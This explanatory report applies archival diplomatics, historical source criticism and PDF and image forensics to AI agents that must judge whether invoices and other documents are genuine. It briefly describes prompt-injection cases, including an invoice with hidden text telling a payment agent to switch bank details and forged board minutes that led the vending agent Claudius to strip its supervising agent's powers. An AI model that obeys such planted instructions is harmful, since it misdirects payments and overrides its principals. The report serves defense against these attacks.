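# Source criticism and forgery detection as guides for AI agents that must decide whether to trust documents

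## What it means to trust a document

Source criticism means examining documents to decide whether they are genuine and how far to believe their contents. Forgery detection is the part of source criticism that deals with documents made or altered to deceive. Historians, archivists, intelligence analysts and fraud examiners have developed methods for it, some more than three centuries old. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. They now face the same problem, because people give them documents and expect them to act on them.

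An agent that pays a company's bills might receive an email from a supplier the company has used for years, with a PDF invoice attached. The logo and layout look right, the order number matches a real order, and the amount is what the company expected to pay. Only the bank account is new, and a line at the bottom explains that the supplier has changed banks. Suppliers do change banks, so the agent cannot refuse every such invoice, but if it pays the wrong account, the money may be gone within minutes.

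Criminals send such invoices regularly. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles figures from British banks and payment firms, counts 2,305 cases of "invoice and mandate" fraud in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million. In this fraud, the victim means to pay a legitimate payee, but a criminal redirects the payment, often after intercepting emails or taking over an email account. Business and other non-personal accounts made up 1,217 of the cases and £28 million of the losses, or about £23,000 a case. Across all accounts, both cases and losses were the lowest since the series began in 2020, but victims got back only 48% of the money.

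Replacing the clerk with an agent also makes it less clear who pays for a mistake. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary published by the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova describes a hypothetical case. A very small firm lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster sends one with hidden text that instructs the agent to use new bank details. The firm's bank can argue that the firm authorised the payment by giving the agent authority to pay. The British rules on reimbursing fraud victims refer to deceiving "a consumer" and leave it unclear what happens when the fraudster deceives software.

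### Authenticity, integrity, reliability and accuracy

"Can the agent trust this invoice?" combines several questions. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, offers the clearest vocabulary for separating them. She adapted the study of medieval charters to modern office records and then to digital ones.

Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) defines a record as authentic when it is the document it claims to be. The invoice is authentic if the supplier issued it on the date it bears and nobody has altered it since.

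A document has integrity if it has not changed since its issuer released it. Duranti, in *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* (2009), treats authenticity as identity plus integrity, where identity covers whatever distinguishes a record from every other, such as its dates, the business it belongs to and the people who took part in making it. A document can therefore have integrity without being authentic. An invoice that a fraudster composed from scratch has perfect integrity if it reached the agent exactly as the fraudster sent it. On Duranti's account, the file's bits can change as long as the record still conveys the message it conveyed when its maker first saved it, so a careful conversion from one file format to another preserves integrity.

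Duranti treats a record's author and originator as separate parts of its identity. The author is the person or organisation that has the authority to issue the record, or in whose name it was issued. The originator is the person or organisation whose electronic address it was sent from. For most genuine invoices, the supplier is both. If a criminal takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice, the address is still the supplier's, but nobody with authority at the supplier issued the invoice. An agent that checks only the sender's address therefore checks the originator but learns little about the author.

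Reliability is the capacity of a record to stand for the facts it is about. In Duranti's example, an official can treat a reliable certificate of citizenship as the fact that the holder is a citizen. In the 1995 article, reliability has just two sources, the completeness of the record's form (a date and a signature are the most common requirements) and the degree of control over how people make it. Duranti compares two original memos from the same manager. One carries a personal signature and goes through the records office, and the reader can safely act on it. The other goes straight to an employee by email, with no copy filed and no acknowledgement requested, and the reader should verify it first. Sealing or time-stamping the second memo would help prove that it is authentic but would not make it more reliable.

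For the invoice, this means looking at the supplier's office. Even an authentic invoice is rather weak evidence of where the supplier wants its money if any clerk there can retype the bank details in a template. It is much stronger evidence if two people must approve a change of account.

Accuracy is a property of the individual data inside a record. The glossary of InterPARES, a long-running research project on preserving digital records that Duranti directs, defines it as the degree to which data or records are "precise, correct, truthful, free of error or distortion". Older scholarship treated accuracy as part of the other qualities, but Duranti separates it for digital records because data are easily corrupted when they move between people or systems. One wrong digit in an account number is a failure of accuracy in an otherwise sound invoice, and the agent can introduce that error by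 misreading a scan.

The meanings of "authentic" and "genuine" have shifted over time, which causes confusion in the literature. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, called a document "authentic" if it had all the elements designed to give it authenticity, and "genuine" if it truly was what it purported to be. In this report, both words have the second meaning. The older distinction is still useful for describing a common mistake, which is to assume a document is genuine because it has those elements. A logo, a tax number and a correct order reference are designed to give an invoice authenticity, but a forger can copy all of them.

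### A forged document can be true

Whether a document is authentic and whether its contents are true are independent questions, and all four combinations occur.

The ordinary case is authentic and true: the supplier sent the invoice and really has moved its account.

Duranti's example of a document that is authentic but false is a birth certificate on which the registrar accidentally entered the wrong date. The right office issued it in the right form, and a later annulment does not change the fact that it was genuine when issued. A supplier's own invoice that charges for twelve boxes when ten arrived is also authentic but false, whether the overcharge was accidental or deliberate.

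Medieval archives contain many forged documents whose contents are true. Fire and war destroyed charters, and owners who lost them had no other proof of their rights, so they wrote replacements containing the same information. Suppose a monastery has held a piece of land for two centuries, loses the king's charter in a fire, and produces a new "royal" charter with a counterfeit seal. The king never saw the new charter, but it correctly states that the monastery owns the land.

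A 2025 case involved documents that were both forged and false. Anthropic had set up an AI agent called Claudius to run a vending business in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, a reporter gave Claudius a PDF that purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission of fun, and then the minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. The minutes said the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit activity. The same article, as preserved by the AI Incident Database, reports that the boardroom coup succeeded. Today's models are much stronger, but better reading would not solve this problem, because the minutes were well formed and nothing on the page could show whether a board existed.

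The bill-paying case does not fit neatly into any one of the four boxes, because a document contains many statements and each can be true or false. In a typical redirected invoice, the company did order the goods, the amount is right and the debt is real. Only the account number is false. An agent that compares the invoice with the purchase order will find that they match, as the criminal expected. An agent that detects the forgery might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the company owes the supplier nothing.

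Sometimes nobody can tell whether a document was tampered with or just badly kept. Duranti describes such a case in *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*. In 1996, a Canadian commission of inquiry into the country's military deployment to Somalia asked for the message logs of the national defence headquarters. The database had empty entries, missing serial numbers and duplicate ones. Investigators found no evidence of tampering, but they could not rule it out because security was ineffective, nobody audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record. Poor record-keeping had undermined the logs as evidence, even though nobody had proved any entry false.

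### Four traditions and their questions

Diplomatics is the oldest of the four disciplines. It is related to diplomacy only through the Greek *diploma*, a folded document, from which both words derive. Ancient law mostly treated a document as authentic if it was kept in a temple, a public office or an archive. According to Duranti, people therefore deposited forgeries in those places to lend them authority. A modern agent that trusts whatever it finds in the company's shared folder is applying the same rule. The systematic discipline grew out of a quarrel over royal charters. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery, wrongly by Duranti's account. This cast doubt on a whole class of early royal charters, most of them kept by the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine, answered in 1681 with *De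 re diplomatica*, which set out rules for telling real charters from false by comparing them with one another.

MacNeil explains in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* that the first purpose of diplomatics was to corroborate or refute legal claims based on old charters. It examined whether the authority named in a document had issued it. It deliberately did not assess the content, so it offers little help with a genuine charter that is wrong about the facts.

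Historians needed more, because they wanted to know what had happened. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos gave the standard account of their method in their 1898 student manual, *Introduction aux études historiques*. External criticism establishes who wrote a document, when and where, and whether the text has survived without damage or additions. Internal criticism examines what the author meant, whether the author had reason to lie, and whether the author was in a position to know. Honest mistakes matter to historians at least as much as forgeries do. External criticism corresponds roughly to authenticity, and internal criticism to reliability and accuracy.

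Intelligence services had to judge reports about events still under way, from sources who might be lying and whose names the reader often could not learn. They had to decide quickly how much weight a commander should give each report. They usually grade the source and the information separately, a practice that accounts generally trace to British naval intelligence around the start of the Second World War. The grades let someone act on a doubtful report without first settling whether it is true.

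Fraud examination is the youngest of these as an organised profession; the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners dates from 1988. It draws on auditing and on the courtroom study of handwriting and typescript, for which Albert Osborn's *Questioned Documents* (1910) was an early standard text. Examiners ask whether somebody has used a document to take money or hide its taking, and whether they can prove it. They therefore look at motive and office procedure, such as who gains from a new account number and who was able to change it. They can also telephone the supplier to check, a great advantage over Mabillon, who could not write to Dagobert's chancery.

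The bill-paying agent's purpose is most like the fraud examiner's, and its deadline is most like the intelligence analyst's. It also needs the other two traditions, because most of what it can examine directly is a document's form and content.

### What the agent has in front of it

An archivist with a disputed charter can study the ink, the seal and the parchment. Forging all of these well is difficult, and each is evidence independent of the words. A digital document gives the reader no such object to examine. Strictly speaking, it has no original either. Duranti points out that closing a digital record for the first time destroys the original, and that every later opening creates a copy. *A Framework for Digital Heritage* (2010), a set of slides by Duranti, concludes from this that nobody can establish the authenticity of a digital record from the record itself. The reader has to infer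 it from the circumstances in which people created, maintained and preserved the record.

A language model is often one step further away, since it receives material derived from the file. When a user supplies a PDF, the documentation from Anthropic explains, the system extracts the text of each page and gives it to the Claude model together with an image of the page. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for PDFs on models that can process images, but for Word files the system extracts text only. The same invoice saved as a Word file would reach the model without its logo or layout. Developers can give an agent tools to reach further, and the checks it can run depend heavily on which of these it has:

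| Material | What the agent can learn from it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Words, names, dates, amounts | Loses layout, and may include words invisible on the page |
| Page image | What a human reader would see | Shows only the surface |
| The file's bytes | Software used, internal dates, traces of editing | The agent needs a tool to read them |
| Message headers | The route an email took | Often missing once somebody forwards or uploads the attachment |
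| Search | Earlier invoices, company registers, the supplier's website | A forger can publish web pages too |
| A way to contact people | The supplier's or a colleague's own answer | Many agents lack permission, and contact details in the document may be the forger's |

The less visible material in an electronic record matters because the record has several dates, while a paper letter may have only one. Duranti lists the date the author gave the record, the times it was sent and filed, and the time of each later retrieval. A model looking at a page image sees only the author's date, which is the easiest to fake.

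An agent can read ten years of a supplier's invoices much faster than an archivist could, but whether it does so depends on its design. *Banking Done Right* (2025) illustrates what a payment agent may do with an invoice. It describes a digital bank's agent that extracts five fields from a typed request or an image: the recipient's name, the bank, the account or identification number, the amount and the purpose. A validator then tests the fields against local banking rules, for example that the amount is not zero and that the bank exists. These two tests catch malformed payments, but they would pass a well-formed payment redirected to a fraudster's account at a real bank.

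### How much a check should change the agent's mind

None of these materials will usually settle the matter alone, so the agent needs a measure of how much each result counts. The standard one is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the document is forged, divided by its probability if the document is genuine. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one line:

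odds of forgery after the check = odds of forgery before the check × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a check flags 60 of every 100 forged invoices and 2 of every 100 genuine ones, so its false alarm rate is 2%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. If the odds of forgery were 1 to 1,000 before the check, a flag raises them to 30 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, so it cuts the odds by a little more than half. It does not prove that the invoice is authentic, though people tend to read it that way.

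A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, however alarming it looks. This is easy to overlook when success is measured by the number of bad documents caught. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build agents, includes a task in which the finished agent must compare 60 supplier invoices with what the parties agreed and flag those that a human should review. Recall, the share of faulty invoices flagged, makes up 30% of the score because a missed fault is treated as the more serious error. An agent that flagged all 60 would have perfect recall, but its flags would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The benchmark guards against this by basing another 30% on the overall accuracy of the decisions, and the rest on naming the right fault and explaining it. The faults in this task are departures from an agreement and need not be forgeries, but the same arithmetic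 applies to forgery detection.

A company can estimate the denominator, the false alarm rate, from its own past invoices, since nearly all of them are genuine. The numerator, the probability of a result if the document is forged, is harder to estimate because it depends on who forged it. Checking the sender's address may catch most strangers who imitate a supplier, but it will catch almost no forgers who write from the supplier's own mailbox.

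## Examining the file and the image

An agent that receives an invoice as a PDF can examine the file's structure and the page's appearance before judging whether the contents make sense. Both examinations mainly test integrity, and they take so little compute that the agent can run them on every invoice. However, they may reveal nothing if a forger composes a new invoice from scratch or writes one in the supplier's own accounting software.

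### Inside a PDF

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects. One object may describe a page, another the text to draw on it, and others a font or a scanned image. A cross-reference table near the end of the file gives the position of each object, and the file ends with the marker `%%EOF`.

Many PDFs include their own fonts so that the page looks the same on every computer. To save space, software often embeds only the characters the document uses. Someone who edits an account number may need a digit that the embedded font lacks, and the editing program then has to add a second font. The two fonts may look alike on the page, but the file lists them separately.

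The file can also hold metadata, which is information about the document and the software that made it. In *PDF Forensics & the Metadata Conundrum*, Ekholm (2025), who works on PDF forensics at the data company Verisk, recommends checking the creation and modification dates, the program that first made the document, the "producer" that wrote or edited the PDF, and two identifiers. One should stay constant for the life of the document, and the other should change with every edit. An invoice dated March needs an explanation if its file dates from June. So does an invoice that supposedly came from an accounting package but lists an online PDF editor as its producer. This second clue means much more if the agent knows what software the supplier normally uses. Ekholm warns that these fields are mostly optional and easy to edit, and that minimal metadata cannot show that a file is fraudulent.

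The most useful evidence in a PDF often comes from how people saved changes to it. A full save rewrites the whole file. An incremental save leaves the existing bytes alone and appends the changed objects, a new cross-reference section and another end marker. Deleted objects stay in the file, and the new section only marks them as deleted, according to *File Structure*, a chapter of Adobe's PDF manual. PDF software starts from the end of the file, so a reader sees only the latest version, but the earlier one is still there. Signed PDFs rely on incremental saves because appending a change leaves the signed bytes intact. According to corrections to the PDF standard from the PDF Association, the format's industry body, the new cross-reference section has entries only for objects that somebody added, modified or deleted, so an agent can use it as a list of the changes.

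### Reading the file step by step

A language model looking at a page image can do none of this, but an agent that can run code can do all of it in a few seconds. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, gives a worked example. Peter Wyatt of the PDF Association examined PDFs that the US Department of Justice released in December 2025 in connection with Jeffrey Epstein. Wyatt was studying how the department had processed the files, but the same steps work on an invoice:

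1. Keep an untouched copy and open the file with at least two different tools. Wyatt ran two versions of `pdfinfo`, a common utility, on all 4,085 files. One counted 209 files in version 1.3 of the format and the other counted 3,817, because the second tool had missed a version number that later updates had changed.
2. Read the metadata and compare it with the date on the page and the story in the email. Ekholm suggests `pdfinfo` for the bare minimum and ExifTool for the largest set of fields.
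3. Search the raw bytes for end markers. The first Epstein file had three, at bytes 371,775, 372,994 and 373,978. It therefore contained an original and two updates, which together added only about 2,200 bytes.
4. Copy everything from the start of the file up to each marker into a separate file. Each copy should open as the document stood at that point.
5. Compare the versions, both as text and as page images. Ekholm (2025), in *In Defense of the Incremental Save*, lists what to look for: changed prices, names, dates, account numbers and descriptions, and inserted signatures.
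6. Decompress the remaining objects and look for any that the current version no longer uses. Wyatt's utilities had shown no metadata at all, but a compressed part of the first file held a leftover record with the names of two programs and a time of creation, 14:32:05 on 18 December 2025.
7. List the fonts and see which text uses them. Then compare the extracted text with the page image, since words that appear only in the text may be hidden instructions to the agent.

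If the agent checks the invoice that announces a new bank account in this way and finds an earlier version, the change may have an innocent explanation. The Epstein files had updates because the department had stamped a reference number on every page, and the stamp added its own font. Ekholm also describes people who fill in forms and people who use an old receipt as a template, overwriting the customer, items and prices each time. Some files contain a second end marker because software rearranged them for faster viewing on the web, which looks a lot like an incremental save.

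The details that changed can separate these cases. A supplier that reuses an old invoice as a template will change the customer, the invoice number and the items, but has no reason to change its own account number. If the earlier version has the same customer, invoice number and items, and only the account differs, somebody edited a finished invoice to redirect the payment. The supplier might have made the edit itself after noticing that it had used its old account, but I expect that to be rare compared with fraud.

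Careless forgers leave traces of earlier versions in their files. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on computer networks, examined a phishing PDF whose updates preserved an author's name and four different modification dates. Its analyst guessed that the author was reusing one file for several campaigns without knowing that the software kept the old versions.

Finding no earlier version in the file is much weaker evidence than finding one that gives a different account. A full save removes older versions, as does printing the page to a new PDF, and Ekholm complains that too few programs save incrementally in the first place. In the terms of the previous section, finding no earlier version has a likelihood ratio only slightly below 1, whereas the ratio for finding a conflicting one can be very high.

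### What conversion removes

All of this depends on the agent having the file the sender sent. Often it doesn't, because a colleague photographed the invoice, an upload form converted it, or the software around the model passed on only the text.

| What the agent receives | Dates and software names | Older versions | Fonts | Traces in a scanned or photographed page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original PDF | If the software recorded them | If somebody saved incrementally | Yes | Yes |
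| A PDF after a full save | Partly overwritten | No | Usually | Usually |
| A new scan or photograph | Those of the scanner or phone | No | Only as shapes | Weakened |
| A screenshot | Those of the screenshot | No | Only as shapes | Weakened |
| Extracted text | No | No | No | No |

Extracted text loses the most evidence. An attentive clerk would quickly spot a digit in the wrong typeface, a grey box around the account number or a logo with blurred edges. Text extraction removes all of these clues, so the model receives the forged number as ordinary characters, just like the genuine ones around it.

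*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, points out that file conversion and screen capture can also strip out signed records of a file's origin, which issuers add on purpose. A forger may take a screenshot for this reason, but an honest employee may take one because it is convenient. An agent should therefore record that it could not run the file checks, not that the invoice passed them, and ask for the original where the payment matters.

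### What image detectors look for

When the page is a photograph or a scan, its pixels carry evidence of their own. Detectors search for places where one part of the image has a different history from the rest. They mostly use four kinds of trace:

- Splice edges. Text pasted from elsewhere often has an unnaturally sharp or blurred boundary.
- Noise. Cameras and scanners add a faint grain to every image. A patch from another device, or one that an editing program painted in, may have a different grain.
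- Compression. The JPEG format divides an image into small blocks and discards detail each time somebody saves it. A pasted patch may have gone through a different number of saves, or its blocks may not line up with those around it.
- Copies. A forger who needs a 7 may copy one from elsewhere on the page, which leaves two identical patches.

None of these traces exists in an invoice that accounting software exported directly to PDF. The file stores its text as drawing instructions, which the computer follows each time somebody opens it. If a forger changes the account number, the new digits look as clean as the old ones. Image detectors are therefore the wrong tool for the emailed invoice in the running example, but they are useful for receipts, stamped forms and letters that arrive as pictures.

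Generative image models have also weakened the traces that editing leaves in pictures. In inpainting, the user marks a region and describes what should appear there, and the model fills it with new pixels. The model doesn't copy a patch from elsewhere in the picture, so a search for duplicates finds none. The new pixels also tend to match the grain and lighting around them, and they blend in without the hard edge of a paste. Wu, Zhou and colleagues report in *AIForge-Doc* (2026) that changing one number in a photographed document this way took less than a second and cost about one cent.

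### Tests on AI-edited documents

*AIForge-Doc*, published in February 2026, was built to measure the damage. The researchers took 4,061 images of receipts and forms and changed one number in each, using two commercial image models, nearly always Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They gave the model a crop that included the neighbouring characters, then pasted only the altered field back into the original. The median edit covered 0.92% of the image. Many of the altered numbers were telephone numbers or parts of addresses, so the test was not limited to forged amounts.

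They then ran three detectors on 812 forged images and 812 genuine ones and measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forged image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it is | AUC on AI edits | AUC its developers reported on older forgeries |
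|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | General detector that relies partly on noise | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| DocTamper | Detector trained on conventionally edited documents | 0.563 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | General AI model from OpenAI, asked whether any number had changed | 0.509 | None |

TruFor still has a little value here. At its best threshold, it classified 73.1% of the images correctly. If its mistakes fell equally on forged and genuine images, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (0.731 / 0.269). An agent that started with odds of forgery of 1 to 1,000 would end at about 2.7 to 1,000 after a flag.

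The traces may still be there despite this result. When TruFor scored individual pixels, it ranked the altered ones above the rest quite well, with an AUC of 0.916, so the image still contained a signal that the overall score did not reflect. The test also shrank every image to 1,024 pixels on a side, although TruFor can process much larger ones, and shrinking a scan blurs the fine grain that a noise detector needs. The 0.96 comes from photographs, so part of the drop may be due to the change to documents and not to AI editing.

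A second version, *When the Forger Is the Judge*, followed in April 2026 with 3,066 forgeries made by GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model. TruFor fell to 0.599 and DocTamper scored 0.585, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. People picked out the forgeries with an accuracy of 0.501, about the same as chance. (They were not professional document reviewers, whom *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines.) GPT-Image-2 called nearly 85% of its own forgeries genuine. With more detailed instructions it judged them less accurately, because it began to invent reasons. An agent should not expect a model to recognise a forgery merely because the same model made it.

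The corresponding author of *AIForge-Doc* works for Scam.ai, a firm that sells detectors of forged documents and also distributes the data for the second version. The firm benefits if people believe that the free detectors have failed. But the data are available to other researchers, and a group with no apparent link to the firm found a similar problem. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), who work at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, used image models to regenerate 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs in the same way. They set each of six detectors to pass 95% of genuine images. One of the strongest, DDA, caught 73% of the regenerated ordinary photographs but only 59% of the regenerated documents. DDA caught 23% of the documents regenerated with the lightest setting of one model, which changed the originals least.

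Fu and colleagues also found that the evidence is spread unevenly across a page. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which on a document may be blank paper. When the group tested different parts of each image, scores varied more within documents than within ordinary photographs, and dense text gave the clearest signal. An agent could therefore crop the amount, the date and the account number at full resolution and test each one. It would have to reset the threshold, because taking the highest of several scores raises the result for genuine pages too.

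### Good ranking and useless flags

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks documents, but an agent has to act on a threshold. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a detector's ranking ability and its performance at a threshold can differ. The paper tested how well 14 published detectors, without retraining, could identify the altered pixels in eight datasets of forged documents. Three of its authors, including the corresponding author, work for Scam.ai.

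Most detectors give each pixel a score between 0 and 1 and flag anything above 0.5. The benchmark measures the flags with F1, which is high only if the detector flags most of the altered pixels and few of the others. On one set of altered receipts, a detector called FFDN had an AUC of 0.904, which means it generally scored altered pixels higher than the rest. But its F1 was only 0.043, because nearly all its scores were on the same side of 0.5. On six of the eight datasets, no detector reached an F1 of 0.3.

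The main cause is that a document forger needs to change very little. The altered region covers perhaps 10–30% of the image in the photographs that developers usually train detectors on, but it covered only 0.27% to 4.17% in these documents. Detectors tuned for large alterations give small ones low scores.

Lowering the threshold often helps. Choosing it from 200 sample images raised the F1 of a detector called PSCC-Net from 0.104 to 0.319 on one dataset, and 10 images were enough to reach 0.255. For some other detectors, the adjustment had no effect or made results worse. A company should therefore expect to tune a detector on its own documents, and should not treat unflagged documents as having passed until it has done so.

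A bill-paying agent can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these results, because the benchmark computed its pixel scores only on forged images and so gives no false alarm rate for whole documents. The results are also limited because the benchmark contains almost no modern AI editing. The paper describes all eight datasets as older than generative editing, though one, a set of invented identity cards, includes face swaps and text replaced by earlier AI tools.

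Training on one kind of forgery does not prepare a detector for another. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* found that the DocTamper detector scored an F1 of 0.914 on its own kind of test images and 0.045 on the altered receipts. *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023) found a milder effect when it tested how well detectors located text that a neural network had erased, measured by overlap with the true region. A detector trained only on copy-and-paste forgeries, which removed or replaced text with patches copied from elsewhere, scored 0.624. Detectors whose training included neural-network erasures scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

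### Why fake identity cards still fail

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) seems to contradict all this. Vinogradov tested several image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano Banana, and judged the results as a document examiner would. The models imitated the general look of an identity card but not its "structural and forensic authenticity". Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, mentions unstable lettering and overly smooth textures in its summary. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk.

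Both results can be right, because the forgers had different tasks. Makers of identity cards engrave them with lasers, print them by several methods on special plastic and add inks that glitter under ordinary light, all to make them hard to copy. A model that draws a whole card has to invent all of these features, while one that changes a single number on a receipt leaves about 99% of the pixels unchanged. Receipts, like most invoices, also have hardly any security features.

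Vinogradov also relied on expert inspection of selected examples and measured no detection rate, while *AIForge-Doc* tested software. Poor forgeries can pass weak checks, as shown by media reports Vinogradov cites that cards from an underground service called OnlyFake passed identity verification at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment firms. An expert could nevertheless distinguish samples from such services from genuine cards. That finding is much less reassuring for an agent with a compressed photograph of a card than for a border officer holding the card itself.

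### Newer models and wholly generated images

More recent tests show the same contrast between drawing a whole page and changing part of one. *AEGIS* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on sorting scientific images into untouched, partly edited and entirely generated. The model's F1 score was 74.7 out of 100 for entirely generated images and 11.3 for partly edited ones. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) introduces a detector that reached 95.77% accuracy on a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 pictures, so even the newest generators' pictures can in principle be detected. When a picture is entirely generated, a detector can look for evidence anywhere in it.

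*TGIF2*, by Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, describes tools that regenerate the entire picture even when the user asks to change only one part. Detectors that look for a patch with a different history struggle with these pictures, since every pixel has the same new history. Detectors of generated images can still catch them, but cannot identify which part the forger meant to change. An agent that examines pictures therefore needs both types of detector.

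*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out likelihood ratios for entirely generated documents. The researchers tested five detectors on about 6,100 GPT-Image-2 images, including receipts and tables, and about 6,000 real ones. The best detector, NPR, flagged 81% of the generated images and 3.2% of the real ones, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of about 26. FreqNet had an overall accuracy of only 58%, but it flagged 17% of the generated images and just 0.8% of the real ones, which gives its flags a nearly equal ratio of about 20. A pass from NPR divides the odds of forgery by about five, while a pass from FreqNet hardly changes them.

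These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. The real images came from older public collections and the generated ones straight from the model, so differences in file quality may have made them easier to tell apart. NPR was also very sensitive to JPEG compression, which most images undergo when people send them by phone.

The benchmarks also lag behind the image models. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* lists GPT Image 2.5, Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro and several other newer models as available by October 2026, while the document benchmarks above stop at GPT-Image-2. Instead of waiting for the next benchmark, a company can take a few hundred of its own scanned invoices, alter the account numbers in half of them with a current image model, send all of them through the usual email and upload steps, and count how many of each half the detector flags. That gives both parts of the likelihood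 ratio for its own documents, though only for forgers who use that model. Some of the forgeries that pass will contain figures that don't add up. In *AIForge-Doc*, for example, the image models drew new totals to match the surrounding type, but nobody had calculated those totals from the prices above them. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the search for visual traces with a check of the document's arithmetic and dates.

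## Comparing a document with its issuer's habits

A forger who composes an invoice from scratch leaves no traces of editing in the file, but still has to imitate the supplier. Diplomatics, the discipline that grew out of the quarrel over the Saint-Denis charters, can catch such imitations. An office that issues many documents makes them in much the same way, because the same staff follow the same rules and use the same materials. An examiner gathers genuine documents from the same office and period, works out what they have in common, and looks for ways the doubtful document differs.

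The standard for judging a document is the issuing office's usual practice, even if that practice is bad. Between 584 and 628, the Frankish king Chlothar II issued a charter confirming some gifts to Saint-Denis. Its Latin appears in an Oxford University catalogue entry by bsavill (2018), *Seventeen authentic Merovingian royal diplomas survive from before 700*. The charter has *facultatebus* and *pagenam* instead of the classical *facultatibus* and *paginam*. Royal clerks of that period commonly spelled this way, so perfect classical spelling would be more suspicious. Historians accept the charter, though a reader who expected correct Latin from a king would reject it.

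### The parts of a charter

Examiners separate a charter's external features, which belong to the physical object, from its internal features, which survive when somebody copies the text. An invoice has counterparts to both:

| Part of a charter | What the examiner compares | Counterpart in an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Material (external) | Papyrus, parchment or paper, and how the clerk folded it | File format and the software that made it |
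| Script (external) | Letter shapes, abbreviations, layout | Fonts, layout, position of the logo |
| Seal (external) | Design, metal, the cord that attaches it | Digital signature, if there is one |
| Opening (internal) | The issuer's title, the address, the greeting | Company name and tax number, how it addresses the customer |
| Body (internal) | Order of the clauses, stock phrases | Item descriptions, tax lines, payment terms |
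| Closing (internal) | Place, style of dating, witnesses | Date format, invoice number, contact name |

Papal letters show how specific these habits can be. According to CatholiCity's *Bulls and Briefs*, the pope always takes the title "bishop, servant of the servants of God" in the opening of a bull, a papal letter with a lead seal. Papal clerks took much of their wording from collections of standard formulas, and even the rhythm of their sentences can be evidence of whether a letter is genuine.

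The University of Rochester describes a charter from Pope Celestine III that ends by giving the place as the Lateran palace and the date as the fourth before the Kalends of April, in the seventh year of his reign. The university converts this date to 29 March 1197. A date in the modern style would expose a forgery at once. Even a forger who knew the papal style would have to know where the pope was and count the years of his reign from the same day as the papal clerks did. An examiner could also count the dots around the design on the seal, because each pope's seal had its own number.

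An examiner also has to compare a document with others of the same type. Medieval Writing, a website about old scripts, shows a letter of 1213 in which Pope Innocent III ordered the peoples of Ireland to stay loyal to King John of England. It has a plain script, a short date, no witness list and a seal on a hemp cord. These features are all normal for a simple order, but the letter would look wrong in several ways if compared with grander papal documents, which had silk cords. Similarly, a supplier's genuine credit notes may look different from its invoices.

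An agent that receives only extracted text can still compare the internal features. A language model is well suited to noticing, for example, that a supplier who always wrote "payment within 30 days" now writes "kindly remit". An agent that has the original file can compare much more. Duranti's *Digital Diplomatics* distinguishes the formal elements of a digital record, which appear on its face, from its metadata. Forgers tend to concentrate on the face because that is what people look at.

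### A fingerprint of genuine PDFs

El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, a French team, turned the method into software in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (October 2026). They deal with sick-leave certificates that online medical platforms send to patients as PDFs. Employers and insurers have to decide whether a certificate is genuine, and most certificates have no digital signature. Each platform's software produces certificates in a consistent way, so the researchers treat it much as Mabillon treated a royal chancery.

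TrustPaper first builds a "fingerprint" from genuine certificates, which come from the platform itself or through an independently recorded channel. It reads the features described in the previous section, such as the producing program, the fonts and the number of saved revisions. It also reads the QR code that links to the platform's verification page. Simple rules then turn the references into expectations:

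- A value found in at least one reference is allowed, and any other value is foreign.
- A value found in every reference is required.
- For a count, such as the number of fonts, the references set the lowest and highest normal values.
- If no reference has a certain feature, its presence is an anomaly.

Each broken rule has an impact between 0 and 100, which the researchers fixed in advance. The program groups the rules into modules, such as metadata and fonts, and a module's score is the impact of its most serious broken rule. A foreign font, for example, may break one rule about font names and another about the number of fonts, but it is only one edit and counts once. The overall score is:

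S = max(weighted mean of the module scores, 0.9 × highest module score)

A score up to 49 gives the verdict "authentic", which means only that the file is consistent with the references. Scores from 50 to 69 are "suspicious" and go to a human, and higher scores are "falsification".

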